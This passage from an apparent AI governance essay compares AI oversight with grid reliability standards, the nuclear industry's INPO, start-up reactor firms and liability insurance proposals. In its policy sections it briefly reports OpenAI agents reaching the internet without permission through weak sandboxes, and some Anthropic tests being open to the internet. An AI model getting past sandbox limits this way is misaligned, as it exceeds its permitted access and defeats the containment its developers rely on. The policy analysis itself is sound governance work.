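FirstEnergy was also involved in the largest blackout in North American history. On August 14, 2003, some of its lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and switched off. The alarm software in its control room had failed, so operators did not realize what was happening. Power shifted onto other lines, which overloaded, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity.

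Reliability standards for electric utilities were voluntary until 2005, when Congress made them compulsory, with fines initially set at up to $1 million a day. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the standards, and a federal agency approves them. The proposed AI regulator modeled on financial regulators would have much the same structure.

A basic standard requires the grid to keep working if any single major line or power plant fails. AI developers could adopt a version that requires a company to show, before a risky test, that its agents could not reach the internet even if one barrier failed. OpenAI would probably have failed such a check because so many of its sandboxes relied on one software store.

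Compulsory standards cover only the dangers written into them. After a cold spell shut down power plants in Texas in 2011, federal officials recommended better protection against freezing but did not require it. In February 2021 plants froze again, and millions of people lost power for days.

### Utilities and the five conditions

| Condition | Nuclear plants | Electric grid |
|---|---|---|
| Gradable beforehand | Fairly well for familiar designs, though a shared cause of failure can upset the estimate | Fairly well, because engineers can simulate the loss of a line |
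| Stays in place | Usually, but fallout from a severe accident can cross borders | No: a fault can spread across several states in minutes |
| Harm shared by those who do the work | Yes: staff work beside the reactor, and many live nearby | Partly, since operators can lose power at home |
| Affordable to stop | Expensive, but most owners can survive it | Yes for one line or plant, no for the whole grid |
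| Stoppable from outside | Yes: the NRC can close a plant | Partly: regulators can fine companies and order changes |

Nuclear plants meet these conditions better than banks do, and much better than AI developers, for several reasons that have little to do with radiation. Many utilities are regional monopolies, so their customers can't switch when a plant closes, and state regulators usually let these utilities recover reasonable safety costs through their rates. Plants that sell power in competitive markets lack this protection, and several closed in the 2010s because natural gas was cheaper. But even those plants were not competing to replace their reactors with better ones every few months.

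Ellis gives similar reasons why other industries have struggled to copy INPO. Utilities compete less than most companies, use nearly identical technology and have few trade secrets to protect. They also had one crisis that changed the whole industry.

The oil industry had such a crisis in 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed 11 people. The presidential commission that investigated wanted oil companies to set up a safety body like INPO, and warned them not to put it under their lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute. The institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety under itself anyway. A disaster can therefore push competitors to cooperate without making them accept an inspector as independent as INPO.

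AI developers compete for the same customers, guard their methods and replace their models constantly. They share a reputation to some extent. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would cover OpenAI's rivals as well as OpenAI. But an AI developer can gain customers from a competitor's disaster, which a nuclear utility seldom can.

INPO's practice of sharing confidential warnings among operators should work even among rivals. By late May, OpenAI had seen its agents going online without permission. If it had confidentially warned other developers then, Anthropic might have checked its own tests two months sooner and found that some of them were open to the internet. Such a warning need not reveal how OpenAI trains its models.

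### The reactor start-ups

New reactor companies are a good test of whether INPO's model suits commercial newcomers. Many have investors from the technology industry, and they compete with very different designs. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme for new reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers.

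The others gave various reasons or none. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit, because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Aalo, Deep Fission and Last Energy did not rule out joining INPO's programmes, and Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme within the year. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, thought newcomers tended to see INPO as more red tape because they had not yet seen it make a plant more reliable.

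Trade secrets are another obstacle. Place told Gallier that INPO was drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some developers so that they could talk at all. By April, INPO had signed seven, and its programme already included 11 reactor suppliers, some of them long established.

Meanwhile the start-ups were building quickly. The Department of Energy (2026) announced in July that four new reactors had achieved a sustained chain reaction by President Trump's July 4 deadline. Aalo's was one of them, and it reached that point eight months after the company broke ground. POWER's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) put the count at five by November. Aalo's test produced essentially no power, so it was far less dangerous than a working plant and gave INPO less to inspect.

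The usual pressures to join INPO hardly apply to these companies yet. The Department of Energy authorized the test reactors, so they did not need an NRC licence or the insurance that goes with one. The arrangement also brings back an old conflict of interest, because the department was approving these reactors even though Nieh had described it in March as nuclear power's promoter and the NRC as its independent regulator.

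Some of the start-ups may never join the shared insurance layer, because it covers only reactors of at least 100 megawatts. Smaller reactors need at most $74 million of private cover, and the government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million. Their owners would not have to contribute after an accident at another plant, although the public might still blame them for it.

In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a full member. It is not one of the nine pilot companies, but it has a construction permit from the NRC and is building a large plant. One case can't prove much, but it suggests that companies join when they need a licence and have a plant to insure. An AI developer may never reach that point, because it can sell a model without either.

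### What researchers take from nuclear power

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Most critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with many uses, that private companies control it and that it changes fast. Experts also disagree about its dangers, whereas nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful if it supplies concepts, shows past mistakes to avoid or makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

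That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but copying a particular institution requires a closer match. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues from aviation and nuclear power that voluntary bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers founded in 2023, can make good use of the companies' expertise. This seems right for sharing information and writing standards, but it is less convincing for making a reluctant company comply, since INPO has needed both an insurer and the NRC for that.

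Trout (2024) proposes making developers liable for catastrophic accidents whether or not they were careless, up to a limit, and requiring them to insure against that liability. The insurance would pay for harm that a developer could not afford to cover itself. Trout also expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, because they hold back least. Through premiums, they would pay for the risk before an accident, whatever they believed about it.

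*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes a more cautious argument. Insurance can make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay for the damage. It reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions more than make up for this. Critics have found insurers that set prices too low in order to win customers, and others that encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information.

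Trout therefore recommends a single specialized insurer, preferably a mutual, that would cover only catastrophes at a few leading developers. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, since it would then be insuring itself. Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless governments require it. (He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.)

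One objection to insuring AI is that nobody knows what premiums to charge. Nuclear insurers have had few disasters to learn from, so they send engineers to inspect plants and model how accidents could happen. An AI insurer could do the same, but it would face all the problems of testing AI models.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting liability as a reward for developers that a federal body certifies as having adopted strict safety standards. It also warns against treating paperwork as safety, citing research on Japan before Fukushima, where companies followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". A certificate would be worth little if it rewarded that kind of compliance, and the limit would reduce what a developer owes for an accident without reducing the harm.

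A mutual for AI would also have far fewer members than the nuclear scheme. If five developers shared $15 billion of liability equally, each would owe up to $3 billion and bear a fifth of any large loss, compared with about 1% per reactor under Price-Anderson. The developers would have a much stronger reason to watch one another, but they would also have more to hide from one another, so the insurer would probably need its own engineers instead of inspectors on loan from rivals. If one attack method worked against several companies' models in the same week, the members due to pay for the damage would also be facing claims of their own.
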